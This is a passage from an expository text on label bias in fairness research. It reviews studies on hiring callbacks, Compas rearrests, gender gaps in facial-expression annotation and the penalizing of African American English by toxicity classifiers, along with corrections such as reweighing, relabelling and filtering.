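Later work offers more data, but no second benchmark quite like this one. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) provides 15 datasets with both original and corrupted labels, and tests 22 models on them. Random errors had little effect on some models. One type of boosted decision tree lost only a little performance when 40% of the labels were wrong. Errors concentrated in one subgroup did more damage. When they affected 7% of labels, a neural network's AUC fell by 4.4% on average. But these errors again follow a rule that the researchers chose.

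*The Illusion of Fairness*, a 2026 hiring study by Sariola, Button and colleagues, examines real human bias on a much larger scale. It uses an earlier field experiment in which economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés varied the applicant's age and kept skills and experience comparable. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30, but only 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because this design rules out a real difference between the groups, at least on average, the gap reflects the employers' bias.

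Sariola and colleagues then tested a simple kind of rebalancing, in which they randomly deleted older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They tested the resulting classifiers on the employers' actual decisions and on a repaired version of those decisions. To make the repaired version, they used a model to estimate how much being young raised each applicant's chance of a callback. An algorithm then took callbacks away from younger applicants and gave callbacks to older ones until the rates were equal, aiming to change the decisions in which age had mattered most.

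The table shows the results for random forests. A false positive here is a callback for an applicant whose test label is negative. A positive number means that younger applicants received more of these callbacks.

| Training data | Test labels | False positive rate, young minus older |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Employers' decisions | +3.8 points |
| Rebalanced | Employers' decisions | −3.1 points |
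| Rebalanced | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

Rebalancing seemed to overcorrect and favour older applicants when the classifiers were judged by the employers' decisions, but the same classifiers still favoured younger applicants when judged by the repaired labels. The remaining gap for neural networks was 9.5 points. Sariola and colleagues also made the employers' bias about twice as large by removing older applicants with callbacks. The rebalanced random forests then seemed to favour older applicants by 3.8 points on the biased labels, but favoured younger ones by 13.3 points on the repaired labels.

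This is direct evidence that equal rates in the training data can hide label bias, but it has several weaknesses. The repaired labels are a model's estimates, and the classifiers with the smallest gap had an advantage because their training labels were repaired in the same way as the test labels. The published algorithm also gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age had the smallest estimated effect, although by the paper's reasoning it should choose those with the largest. Sariola and colleagues don't report how classifiers trained on the unchanged data score on the repaired labels, so we can't tell how much of the bias rebalancing removed. The classifiers were also poor at predicting callbacks, with an AUC below 0.6, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

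### Where the labels in other benchmarks come from

Most research on fair classifiers uses datasets with a single set of labels. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) surveyed the tabular ones. Many of these datasets can't be used to study annotators, because their labels didn't come from annotators.

| Dataset | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Records: answers to a US census survey |
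| Compas | New offence | Records: arrests and charges |
| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | Records and judgements of a bank |
| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | Attributes such as "smiling" and "attractive" | Annotators at a labelling company |
| Civil Comments, online comments | Toxic or not | Annotators recruited online |

Adult, Compas and German credit have long been popular datasets in fairness research, but they can test corrections for annotator bias only if researchers add the bias themselves, as Ceccon and colleagues did.

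CelebA and Civil Comments contain annotators' judgements, but no independent record shows which judgements are wrong. New people could audit a sample of the labels. Jackson and colleagues cite estimates that up to 10% of the test labels in widely used image collections are wrong, but an error rate like this doesn't reveal bias. The auditors would have to compare errors between groups, such as how often annotators wrongly labelled men and women as not smiling, and avoid the original annotators' stereotypes. "Attractive" probably has no correct label. For facial expressions, auditors can check the labels against the muscle movements that Chen and Joo used.

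### How far biased test labels distort the scores

Synthetic data can show how having only biased labels affects fairness scores. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (2023), Anchlia and Choi trained several classifiers on data with ten features and scored each one twice.

| Training | Accuracy, true / observed labels | Equal opportunity gap, true / observed labels |
|---|---|---|
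| True labels | 72% / 61% | 20 / 4 points |
| Biased labels, no correction | 61% / 64% | 49 / 44 points |
| Biased labels, equalized odds constraint | 66% / 64% | 9 / 9 points |
| Biased labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 60% / 62% | 5 / 2 points |

For every classifier, the gap measured on the observed labels was smaller than the true gap, though sometimes only slightly. The observed labels also made the classifier trained on true labels look like the least accurate of the four, when it was the most accurate by a wide margin. Jiang and Nachum's weights reduced the true gap from 49 points to 5 by spreading the errors more evenly between the groups, but accuracy on the true labels stayed about the same as without any correction.

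Outside a simulation, researchers can still use sensitivity analysis to estimate how much bias in the test labels would overturn a result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applied this method to Compas, a dataset that shares its name with the commercial tool that predicted reoffending for the people in it. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated them as low risk less often. Critics replied that such differences arise when one group reoffends more often.

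But the data record rearrests, and some people who reoffend are never caught. Police may be more likely to miss offences by white people. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor.

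The method is easiest to see with 1,000 white defendants, using the tool's published error rates and a rearrest rate of 39%.

| | Rated high risk | Rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 203 | 187 |
| Not rearrested | 140 | 470 |

The false positive rate is 140 out of 610, or 23%, and the false negative rate is 187 out of 390, or 48%. Now suppose that white defendants really reoffend as often as the records show for Black defendants. About 120 of the 610 people without a rearrest must then have reoffended unnoticed. The data can't show which ones, but the two extreme cases set limits:

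- If the tool rated all 120 as high risk, only 20 of the 490 people who really stayed out of trouble were wrongly rated high risk. The false positive rate falls to 4% and the false negative rate to 37%.
- If the tool rated all 120 as low risk, the false positive rate rises to 29% and the false negative rate to 60%.

Fogliato and colleagues found that no division of the hidden offenders between high and low risk makes both error rates equal for Black and white defendants. The gap in false positive rates shrinks only if the tool rated fewer than 23% of the hidden offenders as high risk, while the gap in false negative rates shrinks only if it rated more than 52% of them as high risk. Between those figures, both gaps are wider than they appear in the records, so the disparity may be worse than it looks even if the true base rates are equal. This calculation treats the records of Black defendants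 as complete, which Fogliato and colleagues consider implausible but assume to keep the presentation simple.

Other conclusions about the tool are even more fragile. Its defenders had pointed out that it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Twenty hidden white offenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10, would be enough for a standard statistical test to reject calibration. That is a worst case, but 30 were still enough when Fogliato and colleagues required the hidden offenders to be more spread out.

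They also built a similar tool from sentencing data in Pennsylvania, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9% of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest, that could explain the whole apparent overestimate. Reweighting the data to remove it might then introduce bias into a tool that had none.

The ranges are wide because Fogliato and colleagues assume little about who the hidden offenders are. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues (2024) developed a more general method that computes the limits of such ranges automatically. They reproduced the limits for Compas and applied the method to other benchmark datasets and other kinds of bias. Stronger assumptions narrow the ranges, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

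## Facial expressions: annotators who see happier women and angrier men

Photographs rarely come with an independent measure to check labels against, so in a 2021 study Chen and Joo compared annotators' labels with facial muscle movements. They also tested whether classifiers learn the gap between men and women from the labels, and which methods remove it.

### Muscle movements as a yardstick

In 1978, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions into numbered action units (AUs), each a small visible movement. Happiness combines raised cheeks and narrowed eyes (AU6) with lip corners pulled up (AU12). Anger combines lowered brows (AU4), raised upper eyelids (AU5), tightened eyelids (AU7) and tightened lips (AU23).

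Labels pass Chen and Joo's test if, for every combination of movements,

P(Y′ = happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(Y′ = happy | AU6, AU12, woman)

where Y′ is the observed label. This resembles equalized odds, but it applies to the labels instead of a classifier's predictions, and the movements stand in for the true label.

They used a program called OpenFace to find the movements. They first compared it with experienced coders on 24,600 photographs. Its results matched the coders' for raised cheeks in 85.9% of the men and 86.0% of the women, and for raised lip corners in 88.7% and 88.5%. For datasets that don't record gender, they used a second classifier to identify it, with an accuracy of 94.5%.

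### Posed portraits and web photographs

Chen and Joo applied the test to two laboratory collections, KDEF and CFD, and three collections of web photographs, ExpW, RAF-DB and AffectNet. People labelled part of AffectNet, and a neural network trained on their labels annotated the rest. The table shows how many men and women were labelled "happy".

| Men / women labelled happy | Neither movement | Raised lip corners only | Raised lip corners and cheeks |
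|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF, laboratory | too few faces | too few faces | 83.8% / 77.1% |
| CFD, laboratory | too few faces | 38.3% / 48.7% | 88.4% / 89.0% |
| ExpW, web | 17.6% / 21.5% | 66.3% / 77.0% | 80.1% / 87.0% |
| RAF-DB, web | 19.7% / 19.2% | 82.2% / 86.8% | 80.8% / 90.5% |
| AffectNet, human labels | 8.6% / 12.5% | 60.8% / 72.5% | 77.8% / 86.0% |
| AffectNet, machine labels | 15.1% / 23.6% | 81.1% / 87.3% | 90.7% / 93.4% |

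Every gap in the table for the web collections is statistically significant except the one for RAF-DB faces with neither movement. About 40 people labelled each RAF-DB photograph and a gap still appeared, which fits the earlier point that voting can't remove a bias annotators share.

Neither laboratory collection shows a significant gap. Chen and Joo attribute this to the fact that experts vet laboratory images, while untrained people label web photographs. But the people in laboratory portraits pose expressions on request, so the labels may mostly record which expression was requested. The collections are also small, with 980 and 1,207 images. CFD's gap for raised lip corners alone is 10.4 points, almost the same as ExpW's 10.7, but it is based on too few faces to be significant.

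For anger, the web collections show the opposite pattern. Among RAF-DB faces with lowered brows, 29.5% of the men and 6.1% of the women are labelled "angry". In the human-labelled part of AffectNet, the figures are 28.7% and 11.2%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for happiness because Chen and Joo controlled for only one anger movement at a time. The four movements have 16 possible combinations, too many for the data. Men with lowered brows may also have tightened their lips more often than women did. The coders' data didn't cover AU7 or AU23, so nobody could check the detector on them.

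The detector also recognised lowered brows more accurately on women (92.8%) than on men (85.4%). Chen and Joo set separate thresholds to equalise the two, which reduced the accuracy for women to 85.5%. If the new threshold counts more women with relaxed brows as frowning, the women in the "frowning" group will look less angry on average, which widens the gap.

The happy labels showed no consistent pattern across racial groups. Annotators were generally more likely to label younger people happy than older people with the same facial movements. In ExpW, for example, they labeled 71.6% of people under 40 with raised lip corners alone as happy, compared with 60.6% of those over 40.

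### Could the detector create the gap?

Chen and Joo argue that the detector's errors are random with respect to gender, so any remaining gap must come from the annotators. This doesn't follow if the women in the photographs smile more often than the men.

The detector's accuracy for AU12 and its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, are consistent with about 42% of the women and 31% of the men in the 24,600 test photographs having raised lip corners. They also fit a detector that is right about 88.5% of the time for both sexes. If these figures are right, 85% of the women and 78% of the men that it marks as smiling really are smiling. Annotators who labelled exactly the real smiles as happy would then produce a 7-point gap among these faces without any bias. In ExpW, the gap among all faces marked as smiling is 9 points.

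Women seem to smile more in ExpW. The published shares imply that the detector found raised lip corners on about 30% of the women and 23% of the men. Imperfect detection could therefore explain much of the gap in happy labels. The laboratory portraits can't rule this out, because men and women posed much the same expressions, so imperfect detection would produce little gap there. Chen and Joo also used the measured strength of each movement instead of just whether it was present, and gender still predicted the label in every web collection. This accounts for women having broader smiles, but not for the detector's mistakes.

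Later work also casts doubt on whether action units are a neutral measure. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Generalizable and Fair Facial Action Unit Detection* (2024) found gender biases in widely used datasets for training detectors, which made detection less fair. Chen and Joo expect people to judge action units more fairly than emotions because each unit concerns only a small part of the face. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *From Deception to Perception*, tested such judgements with 100 photographs of people in pain, edited to change the apparent skin tone or age. Crowd workers rated the action units, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate a pain score between 0 and 16. On one platform, the average was 11.9 when the person looked white and 10.8 when the person looked Black. The workers were not trained coders, and the experiment didn't vary gender, but it shows that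 ratings of single facial movements can depend on a person's apparent race.

Experiments that control the expression itself don't need a detector to measure it. Steephen, Mehta and Bapi (2018) report in *Do We Expect Women to Look Happier Than They Are?* that feminine features strengthen the visual cues of happiness, so a woman looks happier than a man with an equally strong smile. Annotators could therefore label women as happier without holding any stereotype about them.

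*The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions* (Mauersberger, Hareli and Hess, 2026) found a similar effect for anger. Participants saw faces blended in eleven steps from pure sadness to pure anger and had to call each one sad or angry. Their answers split evenly at 53% anger for men's faces and 57% for women's. In a second experiment, participants rated men as angrier than women mainly when the blend contained little anger, and the difference disappeared for pure anger. The blends came from a small number of real people, so some of the effect may be specific to those faces. Stereotypes and the shape of men's faces are both possible causes.

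These experiments make it plausible that part of the gap in the web collections comes from annotator bias, but they don't show how large that part is.

With written descriptions, researchers can instead check annotators' labels against the emotion that the writer reported. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) does this for 1,001 short descriptions of events. Annotators got 27.8% of the labels wrong on men's texts and 23.6% on women's, though the men's texts may have been harder to interpret.

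### Relabelling, balancing and reweighing ExpW

To find out whether a classifier learns the gap, Chen and Joo trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ExpW and tested it on the CFD portraits. They removed the faces that an uncorrected classifier classified most easily and balanced the rest, so that 36.3% of both the men and the women were happy. A fair classifier should predict "happy" equally often for both. Trained on the original labels, the network predicted "happy" for 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men, a gap of 5.74 percentage points.

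They then relabelled ExpW. Within each combination of AU6 and AU12, they switched the labels of randomly chosen men from "not happy" to "happy" and of randomly chosen women from "happy" to "not happy", until men and women had the same share of happy labels. After training on the new labels, the network predicted "happy" for 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men, and the gap fell to 0.0052.

This second training set also had a different mixture of faces. It contained 3,000 faces for each combination of gender and movements, so men and women smiled equally often in it. We therefore can't credit all of the improvement to relabelling. But balancing alone would have left the biased labels in place. With ExpW's original labels, 53.5% of the women and 47.2% of the men in such a set would be labelled "happy", although both groups have the same mix of detected movements.

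Weights could also equalize these shares without changing any labels. For faces with only raised lip corners, a man labelled happy would count 1.08 times and a man labelled unhappy 0.84 times, while a woman labelled happy would count 0.93 times and a woman labelled unhappy 1.23 times. The weighted share labelled happy would then be 71.7% for both genders. This weighting, which Chen and Joo didn't test, would be a form of rebalancing but would depend on the action units as much as their relabelling does.

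They didn't test Kamiran and Calders' reweighing either, which uses only the counts. The published shares imply that about 39% of the women and 30% of the men in ExpW are labeled happy. Reweighing would therefore reduce women's odds of a happy label, relative to men's, by a factor of about 1.5. Among faces with the same detected movements, women's odds are about 1.7 times men's if the lip corners are raised and 1.2 to 1.3 times if they aren't. The correction would be slightly too weak for smiling faces and slightly too strong for the others, but about the right size overall.

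This is partly luck, since the counts reflect both the annotators' bias and women's more frequent smiles. Reweighing would do less well on RAF-DB, because a single factor for each gender can't correct a gap that varies with these movements. Women's odds of being labeled happy there are about the same as men's for faces with neither movement, but 2.3 times men's for faces with both.

### Pulling together faces with the same movements

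Chen and Joo wanted a correction that leaves the labels alone. Their method changes how the network represents faces, using a penalty called a triplet loss. Each triplet consists of a face i, a face j with the same movements and a face k with different ones:

triplet loss = max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + α)

Here d is the squared distance between two faces in the network's internal features, and α is a safety margin. Suppose i is a smiling man, j a smiling woman and k an unsmiling man, and α is 0.2. If d is 0.9 for the two smiling people and 0.5 for the two men, the penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. If training reduces d for the smiling pair to 0.2 and the men's d stays at 0.5, the penalty is zero.

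Training minimizes the usual error on the labels plus λ times this penalty. A larger λ lets the network depart further from the labels. Once smiling men and women have similar features, the network has to make similar predictions for them, even if annotators labelled them differently.

Chen and Joo compared this with four existing methods:

- Uniform confusion penalizes internal features that reveal gender.
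- Gradient projection trains the network against an adversary that tries to guess gender, and removes the part of each update that would help the adversary.
- Domain discriminative training learns each combination of gender and expression as a separate category.
- Domain independent training gives each gender its own output layer and combines the two layers' scores.

The table shows the gap between the shares of women and men that each network predicted to be happy or angry. ResNet-50 was trained on 20,000 faces, and MobileNetV2, a smaller network, on 8,000.

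| Method | Happy, ResNet-50 | Happy, MobileNetV2 | Angry, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.059 ± 0.035 | 0.079 ± 0.009 | 0.064 ± 0.020 |
| Uniform confusion | 0.046 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.021 | 0.044 ± 0.025 |
| Gradient projection | 0.036 ± 0.014 | 0.070 ± 0.036 | 0.031 ± 0.031 |
| Domain discriminative | 0.076 ± 0.024 | 0.064 ± 0.029 | 0.041 ± 0.051 |
| Domain independent | 0.029 ± 0.015 | 0.062 ± 0.035 | 0.021 ± 0.018 |
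| Chen and Joo's method | 0.006 ± 0.020 | 0.028 ± 0.029 | 0.018 ± 0.039 |

Their method has the smallest average gap in every column, but the results vary widely and each comes from only five runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, its lead over domain independent training is about twice the standard error in the first column, less in the second and almost nothing for anger. An average gap of 0.006 can also result from some runs favouring women and others favouring men.

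Chen and Joo report only the gap for each method, not its accuracy, so a method could have closed the gap by making more mistakes about both men and women. They also set each classifier's threshold to maximize accuracy on the test faces, which in practice would require reliable labels.

The comparison is weak evidence about rebalancing. The four rival methods mostly address data composition bias, but by changing the network or its training, and none is plain reweighting. Only Chen and Joo's method used the action units, so it may have done better because of that extra information more than because of the triplet loss. In the anger experiment, Chen and Joo also resampled the training data so that each combination of gender and facial movements had the same number of faces. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity* (2022) likewise combines action units with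 annotators' labels, and extends the approach to ratings of attractiveness.

### Counting faces without checking the labels

Much of the later work on expression datasets measures how unevenly labels are distributed across groups without identifying the cause. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) lists annotators' cultural interpretations as one source of bias. But its measures compare labels across groups without controlling for facial muscle movements, so they can't distinguish annotator bias from a skewed sample.

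Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, treat the excess of happy women and angry men in AffectNet as selection bias. They drew samples of AffectNet with different demographic mixes and trained a network on each. Predictions were less fair when a gender or race was over-represented within particular expressions than when it was over-represented in the dataset as a whole. Skewed data also made the networks less accurate.

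This is a good reason to avoid a mostly female "happy" category. But if annotators require a clearer smile from men before labeling them "happy", sampling equal numbers of men and women with that label would not make the labels comparable. The men in the sample would have broader smiles than the women, and men with fainter smiles would still be labeled "not happy".

### When models do the labelling

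The machine-labelled part of AffectNet shows that a classifier trained on human labels can reproduce the gap between women and men. The network that labelled this part was right about 65% of the time. For faces with neither movement, the gap is 8.5 points in the machine labels and 3.9 points in the human labels. For smiling faces, the gap is smaller in the machine labels. The comparison is only approximate because the two parts contain different photographs.

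Researchers now use such classifiers to examine much larger collections. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) analysed 79,902 faces from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images used to train image generators. In the labels from an expression classifier called Emo-AffectNet, men were associated with anger (0.42) and women with happiness (0.19), on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. The score for anger means that if men made up 59% of the faces, they made up about 76% of those labelled angry.

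The pattern matches Chen and Joo's but doesn't independently confirm it, because Emo-AffectNet was trained partly on AffectNet and may have learned its annotators' bias. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate bias in the images from bias in their tools. They recommend checking the results against human labels, though those could have the same bias.

General-purpose AI models that take video as input can also rate emotions without special training. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) tested five of them on recordings of actors speaking the same sentences with prescribed emotions. Human raters rated women's emotional intensity about 0.055 points higher than men's on a scale from 0 to 1, after Licht controlled for the emotion, the sentence and the intensity the actors were told to show. The women may have acted more intensely, or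 the raters may have perceived them differently.

All five models rated the actors as less intense than the human raters did. For four of them, the gap was significantly larger for men, by up to 0.08 points. If the human ratings are already biased towards women, these models add to the bias. The test recordings came from only about 12 actors, but in Canadian parliamentary debates four of the five models again rated women higher relative to men than people did, while the fifth rated them lower.

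## Toxic language: labels that penalize African American English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, which many African Americans speak some or all of the time. Annotators who don't know the dialect can mistake a friendly remark for an insult, and toxicity detectors trained on their labels learn the same mistake. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give an example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Perspective, a detector that Google's sister company Jigsaw trained on crowd workers' labels, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of AAE understand both sentences as harmless.

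### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues examined two datasets of tweets that researchers often use to train such detectors. Crowd workers had labelled the tweets in one, about 25,000, as hate speech, offensive or neither, and those in the other, about 100,000, as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be AAE. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

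The correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were biased. The smaller dataset began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. If speakers of AAE use some of those terms among friends, the search would collect an unrepresentative sample of their tweets, and selection bias would add to any label bias.

Sap and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same tweets to different people. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and divided crowd workers into three groups. The first saw only the text. The second also saw the estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly. In each group, five workers judged each tweet, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table shows their answers for the AAE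 tweets, with average scores that count "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5.

| Information given | Could offend anyone: "yes" / average | Offends me: "yes" / average |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% / 0.55 | 26.9% / 0.33 |
| Dialect | 33.1% / 0.44 | 23.2% / 0.30 |
| Likely race | 30.1% / 0.44 | 18.0% / 0.25 |

All the drops from the first row are statistically significant except the one for dialect in the last column. Since the tweets were the same, their content can't explain the differences.

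It is less clear which answers are closer to the true labels. Workers who were told the dialect may have understood the tweets better, or they may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise. About 75% of the workers were white, so the experiment also can't show how speakers of AAE would have judged the tweets. The choice of question affected the answers even more than the information about dialect did. When workers saw only the text, 42.5% of answers were "yes" to whether a tweet could be offensive to anyone, and 26.9% were "yes" to whether it was offensive to the worker.

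Prejudice probably accounts for some of the bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Moderation based on such annotators' labels would remove more posts by Black users and miss more of the abuse aimed at them.

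Classifiers trained on the tweets amplified the annotators' bias. The one trained on the smaller dataset predicted "offensive" for 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English (tweets whose vocabulary is typical of white users). For "abusive" in the larger dataset, the rates were 26% and 4.5%. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five flagged AAE at substantially higher rates than standard English.

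### Adding harmless sentences about gay people

Rebalancing has worked well on a similar problem, in which a classifier rates harmless comments as toxic when they mention a minority. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked with comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues attributed this to the mix of examples, since "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

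Every label in a dataset of Wikipedia comments could be correct, and the dataset could still be biased. People who write "gay" in an argument on Wikipedia often mean it as an insult, and the dataset contains too few ordinary uses of the word for a classifier to learn the difference. This is data composition bias, like a shortage of smiling men in a set of photographs.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 training comments. For each overused term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples down to the dataset's average. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that the Wikipedia text was nontoxic, and a check of 1,000 examples found that 99.5% were.

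To test the classifiers, they inserted about 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …", which produced 77,000 sentences. They compared each term's false positive rate with the overall rate and added up the differences:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR for the term|

The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9. When Dixon and colleagues instead added the same number of randomly chosen passages, it rose to 77.7. These figures are too large for one classifier with 50 terms, so they must be totals for the ten classifiers the team trained for each version. On that basis, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the correction and 11 points afterwards. Performance on ordinary comments stayed almost the same.

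The added passages also brought in labels that didn't come from the original annotators. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the additional labels had the same bias as the existing ones and made the classifier less fair. Even if annotators had wrongly marked some harmless comments about gay people as toxic, the Wikipedia passages would have counteracted those labels. Doing the same for AAE is harder because Wikipedia isn't written in the dialect. Somebody would have to find a large amount of AAE text known to be harmless without relying on the same kind of annotator to label it.

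### Weights that take the labels as correct

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, obtained a similar improvement without new text. They imagine a world without discrimination, in which comments that mention gay people are toxic as often as any others. The dataset is a distorted sample from that world. If z stands for the identity terms in a comment and y for its label, each training example gets the weight

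w(z, y) = P(y) / P(y | z)

Multiplying the top and bottom of this fraction by P(z) gives Kamiran and Calders' formula for reweighing, with the identity terms a text mentions in place of a person's group. In the Wikipedia data, 57.4% of the 868 comments that contain "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. If "gay" were the only feature in z, each toxic comment containing it would count as 0.096/0.574 = 0.17 comments and each harmless one as 0.904/0.426 = 2.12. Toxic comments would then make up 9.6% of the weighted total for comments containing the word. Zhang and colleagues also included comment length in z for this dataset, and estimated P(y | z) with random forests.

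They proved that training with these weights is equivalent to training on data from the fair world. By Bayes' theorem, the weight equals

overall chance of entering the dataset / chance for a comment with this z and y

The proof depends on three main assumptions:

- In the fair world, the label is independent of the identity terms.
- A comment's chance of entering the dataset depends only on its label and its identity terms, and is never zero.
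- The comments that enter keep the labels they had in the fair world.

The last of these follows from treating the bias as selection bias, and it rules out annotator bias. Suppose that 100 of the 498 toxic comments containing "gay" are really harmless, and annotators marked them as toxic because of the word. The weights would be the same as if those labels were correct. The classifier would still learn from each of the 100 comments that a harmless remark is toxic, though with a sixth of the usual weight. If annotators had marked every comment of some harmless kind as toxic, there would be no correctly labelled examples of that kind to upweight.

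Zhang and colleagues tested the weights on three datasets. The table gives the false positive equality difference on template sentences, this time averaged across classifiers rather than totaled over ten. The alternative method for the sexist tweets is gender-swapping, which adds copies of tweets with words like "he" and "she" exchanged. For the other two datasets, it is Dixon and colleagues' method of adding text.

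| Dataset | No correction | Alternative | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets (12,097) | 0.147 | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| Wikipedia comments (159,686) | 7.41 | 5.29 | 4.80 |
| Civil Comments (1.8 million) | 3.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

On Civil Comments, the overall false positive rate for the template sentences also fell, from 3.5% to 0.1%. On ordinary test comments, the AUC fell slightly, by 0.004 for Wikipedia, 0.006 for Civil Comments and 0.023 for the sexist tweets.

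These are good results for harmless sentences that mention a group, but the test suits the method. Each template appears with every identity term, so toxicity is independent of the terms by construction, as the first assumption requires. It is also obvious without an annotator that "I am a gay person" is harmless. The experiment therefore measures how well weights correct a skewed mixture, not how well they handle biased labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a follow-up from Dixon's team, explicitly assumes that the labels in its test sets are reliable.

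### Removing two thirds of the tweets

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested similar methods on dialect. They removed spam from the larger of the two tweet datasets, leaving 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets. The annotators had seen only the tweets' text. All the classifiers were versions of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019.

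Some of the methods filter the data down to a third of its size. AFLite removes tweets whose labels simple classifiers can easily predict, on the theory that such tweets contain misleading shortcuts. DataMaps records how confident a model is in each tweet's label during training and how much this confidence varies, then sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard sets. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on each set, and another on a random third of the data for comparison.

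Their other approach keeps all the tweets. It first trains a simple classifier to predict toxicity from only the estimated dialect. It then trains the full classifier in combination with the simple one, so learning what the dialect already predicts would do little to improve their combined predictions. After training, it discards the simple classifier.

Filtering weakened the link between trigger words and toxic labels. The correlation between swear words and toxicity was 0.67 in the original data and 0.58 in both the hard and the ambiguous tweets. But a classifier trained on the hard tweets still flagged 62% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words, compared with 65% without filtering. Training against a model given only the trigger words reduced this rate to 45% but also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 90.4%.

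The next table shows the results for dialect. The last column comes from a separate sample of 12,000 tweets by users who had reported their race. The bottom row gives results for a classifier trained on corrected labels.

| Training data | Correlation of AAE with toxic labels | False positive rate on AAE | Flagged tweets, Black / white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.41 | 16.8% | 12.6% / 7.2% |
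| All tweets, trained against dialect | – | 16.1% | 12.6% / 7.5% |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 13.2% / 8.3% |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8% | 11.6% / 7.3% |
| Ambiguous tweets | 0.30 | 16.0% | 12.2% / 6.8% |
| Hard tweets | 0.29 | 13.7% | 11.7% / 6.4% |
| Easy tweets | 0.53 | 19.5% | 16.3% / 8.5% |
| Relabelled tweets | 0.35 | 12.7% | 10.6% / 6.9% |

Keeping only the hard tweets was the most successful filtering method. It reduced the correlation between AAE and toxic labels by 29% and the false positive rate by 19%, but the gap between Black and white authors narrowed only from 5.4 points to 5.3. Relabelling reduced the correlation only about half as much, yet it had the lowest false positive rate and the smallest gap, 3.7 points. The correlation between dialect and toxic labels in the training data is therefore a poor predictor of how the classifier will behave.

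Filtering probably had partial success because systematic bias is predictable. If annotators usually mark a certain kind of AAE tweet as toxic, those tweets are easy for a model to learn, and a filter that removes easy tweets removes many of them. But filtering doesn't correct the biased labels on the tweets that remain.

The test labels come from the same annotators, so harmless tweets they marked as toxic don't count as false positives when a classifier flags them, and the true false-positive rates are probably higher. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues don't fully trust the slightly lower F1 score of the classifier trained on relabelled data (91.6, against 92.3 for the uncorrected one).

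The comparison of authors doesn't need labels, but it assumes that Black and white users write toxic tweets equally often. It may also include only about 1,100 tweets by African Americans, because they were about 9% of the people in the survey behind the sample of 12,000 tweets. If so, relabelling led to only about 20 fewer flagged tweets by Black authors.

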